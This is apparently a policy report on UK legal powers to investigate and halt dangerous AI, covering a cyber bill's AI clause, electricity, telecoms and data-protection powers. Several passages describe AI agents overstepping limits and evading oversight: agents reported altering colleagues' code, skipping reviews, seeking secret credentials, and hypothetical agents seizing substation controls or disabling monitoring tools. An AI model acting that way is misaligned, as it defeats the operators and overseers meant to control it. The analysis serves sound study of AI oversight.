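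ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The general duties to secure systems and report incidents may therefore matter more in the Bill's first years than the AI clause.

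### Too broad or too weak

Smith objects to the clause's worldwide reach because British companies depend on American and Chinese models, including for cyber defence. In October, for example, someone using OpenAI's tools found a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. If developers delayed their releases in Britain to avoid inspection, British companies would have to defend themselves with older tools.

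The danger is real, but Smith gives weak evidence that this clause would cause it. The research she cites found more delayed or withheld releases in the European Union, at 11 per cent, than in Britain. But Britain had no AI statute at the time, so something other than binding AI rules must have caused at least some of the British delays. A power to investigate after an incident is also less of a burden than having to get approval before release.

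Her criticism of the process is stronger. The government tabled the clause a week before the Lords debated it, at the last stage for substantial amendments. Smith expected that debate to be the only real chance for scrutiny. MPs did discuss the clause on 24 November, but Miller reports that when the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of an incident the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

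Miller, whose company sells security for AI agents, thinks the clause is too weak. He argues that a business cannot lose oversight it never had. When his company began monitoring its agents, it found them changing colleagues' code, skipping compulsory reviews and installing unapproved software. One tried to obtain secret credentials from the company's live systems, but the company's defences stopped it. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task, and a person checking only the final result would probably have missed them.

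Ministers could deal with part of this objection by defining "loss of oversight" to include a failure to set up any oversight. Otherwise a careless company could claim that the clause did not apply because nobody had ever supervised the agent.

Near misses are a bigger gap. The agent that tried to obtain the credentials caused no incident, so Miller expects any report of such an event to be voluntary. This is surprising because near misses were the first example Narayan gave in October of what the Bill might cover. A company has little reason to tell its regulator about an embarrassing failure voluntarily, and the same fault could then cause damage at another company. But if every blocked action counted as a near miss, regulators would receive far more reports than they could read. Regulations could limit a duty to report near misses to attempts to obtain credentials, disable monitoring or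 reach systems that control physical equipment.

### The "kill switch" amendments

Some peers wanted a power to stop dangerous AI as well as to investigate it. Clement-Jones proposed his emergency "kill switch" in September, and Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and engineer, proposed three further amendments to give AISI statutory powers. Lord Birt argued that the Bill covered too little of the economy and proposed an Office for Cyber Resilience, which could recommend adding sectors as threats changed.

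The government resisted all of these proposals and later offered the AI clause. Britain still has no general power to order an emergency shutdown of an AI system. In September, ministers were working on ways to restrict access to dangerous AI systems. Narayan announced in October that the NCSC, AISI and the culture department were planning how to respond when agents cause serious harm, including how to contain the risks, but did not announce a new legal power to restrict access.

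A British shutdown could protect systems in Britain even though, as ministers correctly argue, it would not stop a model from operating abroad. If an agent is damaging a British hospital's systems, disconnecting it there protects the hospital even if the same model continues to run in California. National security directions could provide some of this protection once the Bill is in force. They would not help much if the agent was causing harm through thousands of shops, schools and small businesses, because few of these would be regulated persons.

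A minister who used a general kill switch to shut down a widely used model in an emergency might disable systems that hospitals or banks needed. The minister would also need to know which company could stop the model, and whether copies were running elsewhere. An Act could require labs and large users to prepare for a shutdown, for example by listing the essential services that depend on each model and testing how they would manage without it.

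### An agent out of control in an energy company

Suppose the Bill and its regulations are fully in force by March 2028. A British electricity distributor uses an AI agent to plan repairs. An American lab supplies the model directly and runs it on servers in Virginia. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March, engineers discover that the agent gave itself access to the substation control system over the weekend and changed the settings at two substations, though nobody has lost power.

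The distributor should cut off the agent's access at once, and it needs no order to do so. It must send its regulator a short notification by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a full report by 9 a.m. on Thursday. It cannot wait for a power cut before reporting because, according to Business Quarter, the Bill covers significant incidents that affect a system's security even if they have not disrupted the service. The NCSC would receive the reports too.

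If the distributor hesitated because its repair schedule depended on the agent, a minister could direct the distributor to disconnect the agent and isolate the affected controls. The minister would have a good case under the test, because the agent had compromised systems that could black out a region. Officials would also want to know which other energy companies used the same agent. A minister could direct those companies to suspend it if there was evidence that they had the same weakness.

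The minister could not direct the lab that day unless the lab was already a regulated person. Designating it as a critical supplier would take time, because the regulator would have to let the lab respond. The lab could choose to suspend the agent for all its British energy customers within minutes, so officials should call the lab before drafting an order.

The investigation would need records from both companies. The distributor would have a record of the permissions it gave the agent and a log of activity on its network. The lab might have the agent's intermediate reasoning and earlier tests that showed similar behaviour. A British inspector's power to compel the lab to hand over records in Virginia would depend on the wording of the Act and regulations. Even if they clearly gave that power, collecting a fine from a lab without British assets would be difficult, because American courts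 do not generally enforce fines imposed by foreign governments. A lab with many British customers would still have a commercial reason to cooperate.

The two companies might disagree about whether anyone had lost control. The lab could say the distributor had allowed the agent to create accounts, and the agent had used that permission to finish its task. The distributor could reply that it had told the agent not to touch the substations. A good definition in the regulations would cover an agent that broke a clear instruction, even if careless permissions made this possible.

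A small change in the facts could leave the government with much less information. If the distributor's defences had blocked the agent when it first tried to reach the control system, the event would probably have been a near miss, and the distributor might have told nobody. If the distributor had downloaded an open model and run it on its own servers, it would have all the operating records, but the developer could not switch off other companies' copies, and officials would have to find those companies themselves.

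The incident would not allow ministers to stop the lab from training its next model in Virginia. If that training were in a British data centre, they could direct the operator to isolate it only if they had evidence that the new model threatened the data centre's systems too.

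## Restricting the electricity supply to British AI computing

A data centre needs electricity to train or run a model, and ministers can sometimes restrict supplies without first declaring an emergency. But Parliament gave them these powers to deal with shortages and protect the power system, so a minister who cut off a data centre because of a model it was training or running would probably be acting unlawfully. A large lab could also usually carry on with its computers abroad.

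### From the power station to the data centre

Power stations feed electricity into the transmission network, the high-voltage lines that carry it around the country. Distributors own the lower-voltage lines that take it to most customers, although a very large data centre can connect directly to the transmission network. The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances supply and demand. A data centre buys its electricity from a supplier, which need not own any of the lines.

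According to the UK Government's *Fuel Security Code* (2019), anyone who generates, transmits, distributes or supplies electricity without a licence or an exemption commits an offence. Customers don't need a licence, however much electricity they use.

| Role | Who does it | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Power stations | Generation licence or an exemption |
| Transmission | Owners of the high-voltage lines | Transmission licence |
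| Balancing the system | NESO | Its own operator's licence |
| Distribution | Owners of the local networks | Distribution licence or an exemption |
| Supply | Companies that sell electricity to customers | Supply licence or an exemption |
| Use | The data centre | None |
| On-site generation | The data centre or its contractor | Generation licence or an exemption |

An order to cut off a data centre would normally go to a distributor or a transmission company. But if the data centre generates some of its own electricity, ministers can give it some kinds of order directly.

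### Orders to electricity companies

Section 96 of the *Electricity Act 1989* is the quickest of these powers. It lets the Secretary of State, in practice the energy secretary, order a company "to do, or not to do, a particular thing". It covers every licence holder and anyone with an exemption to generate or supply electricity. The minister must consult the company first but does not need Parliament's approval. The company must obey even if this means breaking another duty under the Act.

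The minister must normally give Parliament a copy of the order, but can withhold it if they believe disclosure would harm national security or someone's commercial interests. They can also make the company keep the order secret on the same grounds, so a lab might lose its electricity without learning why.

An order must serve one of two purposes. The first is "preserving the security of buildings or installations" that companies use to generate, transmit or supply electricity. The second is "mitigating the effects of any civil emergency which may occur". The Act defines a civil emergency as a natural disaster or other emergency that, in the Secretary of State's opinion, "is or may be likely to disrupt electricity supplies".

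Suppose tests show that a partly trained model could help someone make a biological weapon. The model does not threaten any power station or substation, so the first purpose does not apply. The second applies only if the minister can explain how the weapon would disrupt electricity supplies. The minister could say that an epidemic would keep power station staff at home, but a court would probably see this as an excuse.

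The minister has a better argument if the model is good at hacking, because criminals or a hostile state could use it to attack the electricity network. Section 96 supports this argument because it covers an emergency that "may occur" and lets the Secretary of State judge whether it might disrupt supplies. The minister could then describe cutting off the data centre before the training run finished as a precaution against a blackout.

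However, "mitigating the effects" of an emergency ordinarily means limiting the damage, for example by sharing out scarce power. Stopping the training run would be an attempt to prevent the emergency. The minister would also have to explain why they had cut off one data centre instead of strengthening the network's defences, especially if other labs were training similar models. The UK Government's *Electricity Supply Emergency Code (ESEC)* (2026), which sets out how ministers would ration electricity, discusses section 96 only as a way to handle prolonged shortages. The code does not bind a court, but it would make an order against an AI lab look like a pretext.

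The minister would have a strong case if the data centre itself threatened the grid. If AI agents running there had broken into a distributor's control systems, cutting off the site could protect the installations mentioned in section 96. The minister could also act if a training site's demand rose and fell so sharply that it endangered the local network. In either case, the minister should restore the supply once the grid was safe, even if the model was still dangerous in other ways.

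Section 96 requires the minister to consult the electricity company but does not mention its customers. A minister should still hear from the data centre and the lab if there is time, because the Treasury lost the *Bank Mellat* case partly by failing to hear from the bank.

### Orders to power stations

Under section 34 of the *Electricity Act 1989*, the Secretary of State can order the operator of a power station to run it or not. The power originally covered stations of at least 50 megawatts (MW), but ministers lowered the threshold to 10 MW in 1990. It applies to operators without a licence, so a data centre with its own gas turbines could receive an order. So could one with a large bank of backup diesel generators, if together they count as one generating station.

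A court would probably infer that Parliament gave ministers the powers in section 34 to manage fuel shortages. The section is titled "Fuel stocks etc. at generating stations", and most of it concerns how much fuel stations must keep and when they may use it. A minister might argue that the powers also cover stopping a dangerous training run in the public interest, because the section does not state a purpose and comes under the heading "Protection of public interest".

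The Fuel Security Code supports that reading. Under the code, an order to run or not to run a power station starts a "Security Period", which cannot end until the order expires or the minister revokes it. A minister who used section 34 against one lab's turbines would therefore start a Security Period even though the industry had plenty of fuel.

While a lawful section 34 order on running a power station or using its fuel is in force, section 35 lets the Secretary of State tell transmission companies how to carry out their licensed activities. This might include telling them to disconnect a data centre from the high-voltage network, but section 35 does not cover distributors. Anyone who disobeys an order under either section without a reasonable excuse commits an offence and can receive an unlimited fine.

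Stopping a data centre's on-site generators would achieve little if it could draw its power from the grid, but much more if it had no grid connection. According to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), the largest projects proposed in 2025 were AI campuses that would build and operate their own off-grid power supplies.

### Limits on using electricity

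The *Energy Act 1976* can bind a data centre as an electricity customer. Section 1 lets the Secretary of State regulate or ban the use of electricity "at any time" if this appears desirable "for the purpose of conserving energy". Under section 17, an order can apply to "particular persons, premises or undertakings".

Together, these sections give a minister the best argument in energy law for stopping a training run. An order could forbid a named data centre to use electricity for training models above a certain size. The ban would cover electricity from the site's own generators as well as the grid. Preventing a 90-day run at a site that draws 50 MW could save 108,000 megawatt-hours, enough to supply 40,000 homes for a year at 2,700 kilowatt-hours each.

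But if the minister's real concern was the model, saving energy would be a pretext. The order would single out one site when other data centres and factories used as much electricity. If the operator rented the same machines to another customer, the country might save no electricity. A court would ask whether the minister would have made the same order against a film-streaming data centre that used as much power.

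A minister would be legally safer making a general order, such as a limit on the power all large data centres could use on winter evenings when electricity was scarce. An operator might respond by pausing a training run, because it would be easier to interrupt than its customers' websites, but the minister could not count on this.

An order under section 1 also takes time, because the minister must first consult organisations that represent energy consumers and suppliers. The lab would probably hear about the plan as a result. Either House of Parliament can annul the order afterwards. Breaking the order without a reasonable excuse is an offence.

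The other powers in the 1976 Act need an Order in Council, which the King makes on ministers' advice. They therefore belong to emergency law:

| Power | What ministers can do | Order in Council needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity Act, section 96 | Give orders to electricity companies and exempt generators | No |
| Electricity Act, section 34 | Order power stations of 10 MW or more to run or not to run | No |
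| Electricity Act, section 35 | Tell transmission companies how to operate while certain section 34 orders are in force | No |
| Energy Act, section 1 | Restrict the use of electricity or fuel to conserve energy | No |
| Energy Act, section 1 | Restrict use for other reasons, or restrict production, supply or acquisition | Yes |
| Energy Act, section 2 | Give directions to companies that produce, supply or use electricity or fuel | Yes |

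Section 3 allows an Order in Council when the UK must take emergency measures under international energy agreements, or when there is an actual or threatened emergency "affecting fuel or electricity supplies". Concern about an AI model alone would meet neither condition. An Order made on the second ground lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it.

### Cutting off one customer

Britain has detailed plans for disconnecting customers during a shortage, but they work by area. Each distributor divides 90 per cent of its demand into 18 "load blocks" of about 5 per cent each, and disconnects them in turn for about three hours at a time. It keeps the other 10 per cent for protected sites, such as major hospitals. In a long shortage, ministers could start these disconnections with an order under section 96 or the 1976 Act.

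NESO can start similar disconnections in a short crisis without using ministers' emergency powers. Ofgem (2026), the energy regulator, approved new rules for this in July, and they took effect on 13 August. NESO can use them only if it has at least eight hours' warning of the shortage. Distributors must make eight blocks available for disconnection within eight hours and 14 within 24 hours, or as soon as they reasonably can. They reserve the other four for sudden emergencies, when they can disconnect up to 20 per cent of demand with little or no notice.

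Disconnecting a whole block would be a poor way to stop a training run. If a distributor's total demand is 4,000 MW, each block uses about 200 MW, so cutting off a 50 MW data centre would also cut off about 150 MW of demand from other customers. Three hours later, the distributor would move on to the next block and reconnect the data centre.

Engineers can disconnect a data centre more precisely if it has its own high-voltage circuit, known as a discrete feeder. The UK Government's emergency code describes how a distributor can use such a circuit to keep one site connected while disconnecting its neighbours. The distributor should also be able to disconnect only that site. A data centre large enough to train a frontier model probably has a dedicated connection, so the main obstacle to cutting it off is legal. A smaller data centre may share its circuit with homes or a hospital, and disconnecting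 that circuit would cut their power too.

Large data centres normally have batteries and generators for power cuts. A site with two days' fuel could keep working through a three-hour disconnection. If the cut was permanent, the lab would have time to send its latest saved copy of the model abroad. To stop the machines at once, the minister would have to stop the generators too, and show that doing so was lawful.

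Cutting the power would also harm other customers if the lab shared the data centre, which might hold hospital records and process bank payments as well as train models. The emergency code lets data centres that are vital to essential services apply for protection from planned disconnections, but they must show that standby generators would not be enough. In a shortage, a protected site must reduce its consumption to what its critical work needs, as far as is reasonably practicable. It might then have to pause a training run while keeping the hospital records online.

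No such duty applies when electricity is plentiful. An order to cut off the whole building would be hard to defend as proportionate if the operator could switch off the lab's machines alone.

### New connections and planning permission

Ministers have more influence over unbuilt data centres, because these still need grid connections. According to the UK Government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026), projects wanting to draw power from the transmission network had asked for 96 gigawatts (GW) by the end of June 2025. About 140 data centres accounted for roughly 50 GW of this, although many of the applications may be speculative.

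The Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 gives ministers and the regulator temporary powers to change electricity licences and connection agreements, including the order in which projects connect. But they can use these powers only to improve the process for managing connections, so they could not move a lab to the back of the queue because its models were dangerous.

Ministers could more easily withhold special help. In March 2026 the government proposed reserving network capacity for projects of strategic national importance, such as those in its AI Growth Zones. It had already started helping selected projects seek earlier connections. Ministers could try making safety testing by AISI a condition of such help. They should publish the condition before companies apply and be ready to explain how it serves the scheme's purpose. A lab that refused would stay in the ordinary queue, which could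 delay its British data centre but would not affect the sites it already used.

A new data centre also needs planning permission. Local councils usually decide, but ministers can take over important applications. Both have to decide on planning grounds, such as noise, traffic and the effect on the landscape. The computers' workload has little to do with land use, so a refusal based on AI risk would be open to challenge. Closing a completed site through planning law would be even harder and would usually require compensation.

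### How much computing a cut would remove

The largest AI data centres are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the biggest, built by Amazon for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 MW for its computers in November 2026. Colossus 2 could draw 946 MW and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

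Public figures for the power of working British AI sites are patchy, so the table below uses three assumed sizes for the British site. The hypothetical lab also has an American site the size of New Carlisle, and the chips at both sites are equally efficient. The lab has just started a 90-day training run across both sites when ministers cut off power to the British one, and it continues the run at the American site alone.

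| Power of the British site | Share of the lab's computing | Delay to the run |
|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | 2.4 per cent | 2 days |
| 50 MW | 4.6 per cent | 4 days |
| 100 MW | 8.8 per cent | 9 days |

A lab with more computing abroad would lose a smaller share of its capacity. If it had 2,000 MW abroad, a 50 MW British site would provide only 2.4 per cent of its total.

Britain would have to build quickly to maintain its share of AI computing. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. According to Uptime Intelligence, North America accounted for 80 per cent of the power in companies' 2025 proposals for giant data centres. If companies built all 50 GW of the data centres waiting to connect to the grid in Britain, they would equal about 48 New Carlisles, but the government says demand on that scale is far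 beyond what the network can reasonably support.

A British power cut would have a greater effect if the lab was doing the whole training run in Britain, because cutting off a 50 MW site and its generators would then stop the run. But a lab with access to New Carlisle could restart from a saved copy using less than 5 per cent of the New Carlisle site, if it was willing to delay other work there. A small British lab with no computers abroad would have to rent some or wait, even though its model was probably less capable.

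## Directing telecommunications companies

An AI service reaches its users through cables and phone masts. Until 2018, section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister order the companies that run them to do almost anything that seemed necessary for national security or for relations with a foreign government. The power resembled section 96 of the Electricity Act, but the minister did not have to point to an emergency or a threat to the network. According to Open Rights Group's *Telecommunications Act 1984*, any Secretary of State could give an order, orders had no expiry date, and the minister could forbid the company to reveal them.

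Ministers used section 94 mainly for surveillance. The Home and Foreign Secretaries ordered networks to hand over bulk communications data, which showed who had contacted whom, to MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2016). GUARDINT's *How bulk acquisition works* counts 15 such orders in force in 2016, and Statewatch's *UK* quotes a Guardian report of eight others, which provided for emergency services and protected security personnel. The tribunal held that the bulk collection had breached the right to privacy until November 2015, when the government first admitted it.

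Parliament repealed section 94 through *Minor and Consequential Provision*, a schedule to the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and the repeal took effect in stages between March and August 2018. A minister who wants to give orders to a telecoms company must now choose between these powers:

| | Designated vendor direction | Section 132 direction | National security notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Necessary for national security, and proportionate | Reasonable grounds for believing it necessary for public safety, public health or national security | Necessary for national security, and proportionate |
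| Who must obey | Public telecoms providers | Providers of networks, communications services or associated facilities | Telecommunications operators in the UK |
| Outside approval | None | None, and Ofcom must carry out the minister's decision | A Judicial Commissioner |
| Penalty | Up to 10 per cent of the turnover of the provider's telecoms business, or £100,000 a day if it continues | A criminal fine | A court injunction |
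| Known uses | Huawei, 2022 | The Act does not require publication | Recipients must keep notices secret |

### Suppliers that ministers distrust

*Security of public electronic communications networks and services* (2021), a group of sections that Parliament added to the Communications Act 2003, lets ministers control which suppliers telecoms companies use. The minister first names a supplier in a designation notice. The minister can then issue a designated vendor direction that bans particular telecoms companies from using the supplier's products, restricts how they use them, or requires the companies to remove, disable or modify the products.

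In choosing a supplier, the minister can consider, among other things, the security and reliability of its products, who owns it, where it is based and whether someone could pressure it to act against British interests. The supplier need not come from a hostile country.

The minister must consult the supplier and the telecoms companies if reasonably practicable, and must give Parliament copies of the notice and the direction. But if openness would harm national security, the minister can skip either step, withhold the reasons and order the recipients to keep quiet. A direction can therefore be almost as secret as an order under section 94. The minister can also give an "urgent enforcement direction", but only against someone who appears to have broken an existing direction or its secrecy rules.

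### The Huawei directions

Ministers used these powers against Huawei, a Chinese maker of network equipment. The government had decided what it wanted long before it had the power to order it:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2020 | Ministers decide that Huawei must be out of 5G mobile networks by the end of 2027 |
| 17 November 2021 | The new powers come into force |
| 18 February to 21 March 2022 | Ministers consult Huawei and 35 telecoms companies |
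| 13 October 2022 | Ministers issue directions to all 35 companies |
| 28 January 2023 | Deadline to stop using Huawei in mobile access networks at sites significant to national security |
| 31 October 2023 | Deadline to limit Huawei to 35 per cent of full-fibre networks |
| 31 December 2023 | Deadline to remove Huawei from the core of each network |
| 31 December 2027 | Deadline to remove Huawei from 5G networks |

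The whole process will have taken almost seven and a half years. Passing the Act, consulting and drafting took the first 27 months, but a minister acting against another supplier today could use the existing Act. Part of the ban took effect as soon as the UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* came into force on 14 October 2022. From then on, companies could not install more Huawei equipment in 5G networks, except to maintain what they already had.

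Removing old equipment was expensive. The digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, told MPs that restricting and then banning Huawei would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion, according to the House of Commons' *UK Telecommunications* (2020). BT put its own costs at £500 million. It had to move 30 million customers to new systems and missed the deadline for its core network with 99 per cent of the data moved, as BNN Bloomberg's *BT Falls Short of Huawei Rip-Out Deadline With 99% Data Moved* reports. Ministers had already postponed that deadline by 11 months. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) gave the reason that keeping the original date could have caused a few companies' networks to fail.

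Ministers can use a direction to stop a company from adopting a supplier, as well as to make it remove one. Some of the 35 companies did not use Huawei, but ministers included them because they were large enough, or important enough in their region, for a later switch to Huawei to threaten national security.

Like Bank Mellat, Huawei complained of being singled out. It argued that its rivals' equipment carried the same risks and that ministers should regulate the whole industry. In the UK government's *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022), ministers cited Chinese intelligence law, years of critical engineering reports, the effect of American sanctions and Huawei's large market share, and concluded that together these risks significantly exceeded those from other suppliers. A minister who wanted to designate one AI lab would need to make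 a similar comparison with its competitors.

### Suspending a provider under section 132

Under *Communications Act 2003, Section 132* (2003), the minister can order Ofcom to suspend or restrict a provider's right to run a network or service. The suspension takes effect when Ofcom notifies the provider, unless Ofcom sets a later date, and does not expire automatically. Ofcom must hear from the provider as soon as practicable afterwards, and can require the provider to compensate its customers. A provider that continues to operate in breach of the suspension or restriction commits an offence under *Powers to deal with emergencies*, the part of the Act that contains section 132.

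This power suits AI better than the energy powers do, because it covers "any threat to public safety or public health", whether or not the threat involves the network. A minister who feared that a model would help someone make a biological weapon could give that as the reason, but would still have to show that suspending or restricting the provider was necessary to protect the public.

Section 132 also covers private networks. The Communications Act defines a network as a transmission system that carries signals of any description, and a training cluster consists of thousands of chips joined by high-speed links. A minister might therefore claim that whoever runs the cluster provides a network, and tell Ofcom to suspend that network, which would stop the training run. A court would probably reject this argument, because the section refers repeatedly to the provider's customers, which suggests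 a business that carries communications for other people. Parliament is also unlikely to have intended Ofcom to shut down computers by suspending the links between them.

### National security notices

Section 252 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is the closest replacement for section 94. It lets a Secretary of State issue a notice requiring a telecommunications operator in the UK to take specified steps that the minister considers necessary for national security. These steps can include helping the intelligence services or dealing with an emergency. A notice cannot replace a warrant where the law requires one.

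Unlike section 94, the Act requires a Judicial Commissioner (a serving or former senior judge) to approve each notice. The minister must also consult the operator before giving a notice. The operator can then ask the minister to review it, and need not carry out the disputed parts during the review. A notice is therefore too slow for a training run that will finish next week, unless the operator is willing to help.

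The Act defines a telecommunications operator broadly enough to include companies that help people create, manage or store communications online. A London lab that offers a chatbot might qualify. Ministers could then try to serve a notice on the lab itself, requiring it to shut down a training run as a step necessary for national security.

The wording partly supports this argument, but accepting it would stretch an Act about surveillance and intelligence into a general power over AI research. A Judicial Commissioner might refuse to approve the notice, and a court would want clearer wording before concluding that Parliament had given ministers so much power. Ministers would have a stronger legal case if they asked a telecoms company to help GCHQ defend a lab against hackers.

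### An AI supplier inside a telecoms network

The vendor powers are well suited to one AI problem, that of a telecoms company letting an unreliable model run part of its network. In *Minister Lloyd speech at techUK Future Telecoms Conference 2026*, the digital economy minister Lloyd (2026) said technology firms are already "reshaping how mobile services are delivered".

Suppose a mobile company uses an American lab's agent to reroute traffic and repair faults, and AISI finds that the agent sometimes disables monitoring tools that obstruct its work. The minister could designate the lab because its product is insecure, and order mobile companies to stop using the agent. Replacing the software might take weeks, rather than the years it took to replace masts, although a company that had dismissed its engineers would need longer.

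Ministers could also adapt conditions from the Huawei direction, which covered software as well as hardware. It required telecoms companies to assess most updates before installing them and to have skilled staff watch Huawei's remote access in real time. For an AI agent, this could mean testing each new version of the model and having engineers monitor its actions. The direction also required companies to help the NCSC test Huawei equipment. A similar term would let the NCSC examine a model through the telecoms company's access, even if the lab had refused AISI access.

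A direction would be harder to draft if the lab's model came inside another company's product. Jackson (2026) reports in *VodafoneThree begin UK rollout of new AI-ready 5G Massive MIMO mobile network* that in November 2026 VodafoneThree began installing "AI-ready" antennas made by Ericsson. If such equipment contained a lab's model, the lab might say that Ericsson was the supplier. The Huawei direction dealt with this problem by covering any item with components that Huawei had designed, but the Act itself refers to goods and services that the designated supplier provides or makes available.

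A vendor direction could not control the lab's research. It applies only to products that telecoms companies use in connection with their networks and services, so those companies could probably still use the lab's model to write job advertisements.

### Cutting a data centre's connection

A vendor direction cannot disconnect a data centre, because it controls what telecoms companies buy, not whom they serve. Section 132 is more promising. Under it, Ofcom could restrict a network company's right to provide service by excluding the circuits that serve a named site, while the company's other customers would stay connected.

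Ordering a telecommunications company to disconnect a data centre would be easiest to justify when the danger comes through that connection. If agents in a British data centre were attacking other companies, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, disconnecting the site would cut them off from their targets. The minister would have a strong case if the lab could not or would not stop the agents itself.

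Disconnection would do much less to stop a training run. The chips exchange data inside the building, so they can keep working without the internet if the training data is already there. The lab's engineers could go to the site to supervise the run. A run spread across several sites would be interrupted, but the lab might continue it at one of them from a saved copy.

The minister could argue instead that disconnection would stop the weights from leaving. This is a better reason, but speed and secrecy would matter. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second could send abroad in less than three minutes. Section 132 does not require a warning to the lab. Someone could still carry the weights out of the building on a portable drive after disconnection, and officials would need another power to control the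 drive.

Large data centres often have connections from several network companies, so Ofcom might have to restrict all of those companies at once. If the lab shared the building with other customers, engineers would also have to identify the lab's circuits, because disconnecting everyone would be as hard to justify as cutting power to the whole building.

### Blocking an AI service for the public

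If ministers wanted to stop people in Britain from using a model, Ofcom could bar every broadband and mobile company from providing access to the addresses of a particular AI service. Section 132 allows restrictions "in the respects set out in the direction", and its public safety test would cover a chatbot that was giving out working instructions for a nerve agent and that its developer refused to withdraw.

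The section was still not designed for this use. The broadband companies have done nothing dangerous, and the restriction would be aimed at somebody else's service. The restriction would also affect the free expression of millions of users, so a court would ask whether ministers had a less drastic option. In some cases they would, because the Online Safety Act has its own procedure for court-ordered blocking. A temporary restriction during an acute danger might survive a legal challenge, but an indefinite ban on a popular chatbot would be much less likely to.

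People could also get around a block by using a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country. British businesses might reach the same model through another company's app, or through a cloud provider whose addresses also serve thousands of unrelated websites. Blocking those addresses could make those websites unreachable too.

None of this would stop the lab from training its next model in Texas, because the chips there do not need British networks to exchange data. Staff in London might lose remote access, but they could hand the work to American colleagues.

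## Stopping the use of personal data to train AI

The Information Commission, still known as the ICO after its old name, can order a company to stop using personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. Labs train their models on vast amounts of text and images from the internet, much of it by or about such people. An order could therefore stop a lab from training on some of this material, even if its chips are abroad. But the ICO can make an order only to correct a breach of data protection law, and it does not appear to have ever made one to stop a lab from training a model.

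### What counts as a breach

Section 149 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lists the breaches that can lead to an order. The most important for AI training is using personal data without a lawful basis. A lab cannot ask everyone on the internet for consent, so labs usually rely on their "legitimate interests". To do so, a lab must have a legitimate purpose, show that it needs the data to achieve it, and check that people's rights do not outweigh it. Special category data, such as data about health, religion or sexuality, needs a further justification. A lab must also tell people how it uses their data, deal with their objections, and assess serious risks before it starts.

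A lab cannot excuse itself by saying that it collected personal data by accident or that its competitors do the same. The regulator rejected both arguments in 2024 and said there was no "AI exemption", according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*.

### From first questions to an order

The ICO would normally work through the following steps. The last column shows how quickly it can require a company to comply in an urgent case.

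| Step | Section of the 2018 Act | What the ICO can do | Shortest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information notice | 142 | Demand information and documents | 24 hours |
| Assessment notice | 146 | Inspect premises, equipment and the handling of data, or require an expert report | None if the ICO suspects a breach, otherwise 7 days |
| Interview notice | 148A | Make a current or former manager or worker answer questions | 24 hours |
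| Preliminary enforcement notice | None | Warn the company of a likely order and invite its comments | Not applicable |
| Enforcement notice | 149 and 150 | Order the company to take specific steps or to stop doing something | 24 hours |
| Penalty notice | 155 | Fine the company | At least 21 days for comments before the fine |

A company does not have to comply with a non-urgent information, assessment, interview or enforcement notice until the appeal period, normally 28 days, has ended. If it appeals, it does not have to comply until the case ends. An urgent enforcement notice takes effect despite an appeal, but the ICO must give reasons for the urgency, and the company can ask a court under section 164 to remove the notice's urgent status or extend the deadline.

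Suppose a whistleblower tells the ICO on a Monday morning that a London lab has started training a model on millions of private messages. The ICO could send an urgent information notice at noon and have the lab's answers by noon on Tuesday. If it issued an urgent enforcement notice at noon on Wednesday, the lab would have to stop the training by noon on Thursday. The ordinary procedure for both notices would take at least eight weeks, plus the time the ICO needed to study the answers and hear the lab's comments.

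The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 strengthened the ICO's powers in these investigations from 5 February 2026. It created interview notices, confirmed that the ICO can demand particular documents, and allowed the ICO to make a company commission and pay for a report by an approved expert. The interview power has no time limit for former employees, according to Llewellyn and Hewson's *Inside the ICO's new enforcement toolkit* (2026), so the ICO could question an engineer who left a lab years ago. It could also have an independent expert check whether a model reproduces people's private details. According to CMS, knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer in an interview is a crime.

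Under section 157, the maximum fine for the most serious breaches is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A lab with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore have to pay £400 million. The same maximum applies to a company that disobeys an enforcement notice. For some other failures, such as an inadequate risk assessment, the maximum is £8.7 million or 2 per cent. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a company that admits the breach and settles early could get up to 40 per cent off its fine.

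Appeals go to the First-tier Tribunal, which can re-examine the facts and decide that the ICO should have used its discretion differently. A lab would therefore have a better chance of overturning an ICO order on appeal than a minister's decision in a judicial review.

### When the law reaches a company abroad

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) applies when a company uses personal data in the context of the activities of a UK establishment, even if the computing happens elsewhere. It also applies to a company with no UK establishment if its use of the data relates to offering goods or services to people in the UK or monitoring their behaviour there.

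Clearview AI, an American company, is testing the rule on monitoring in court. It collects photographs of faces from the internet and lets its customers search them. In May 2022 the regulator fined it £7.5 million and ordered it to stop collecting images of UK residents and to delete those it had. The First-tier Tribunal overturned both decisions in 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement and government bodies.

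The regulator won its appeal in October 2025 on three of four grounds. The Upper Tribunal decided that Clearview's work related to monitoring people in Britain, and that having foreign governments as customers did not exempt it, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Legal IT Insider's *Clearview AI's UK ruling* explains that automated collection can count as monitoring even if no human watches anyone.

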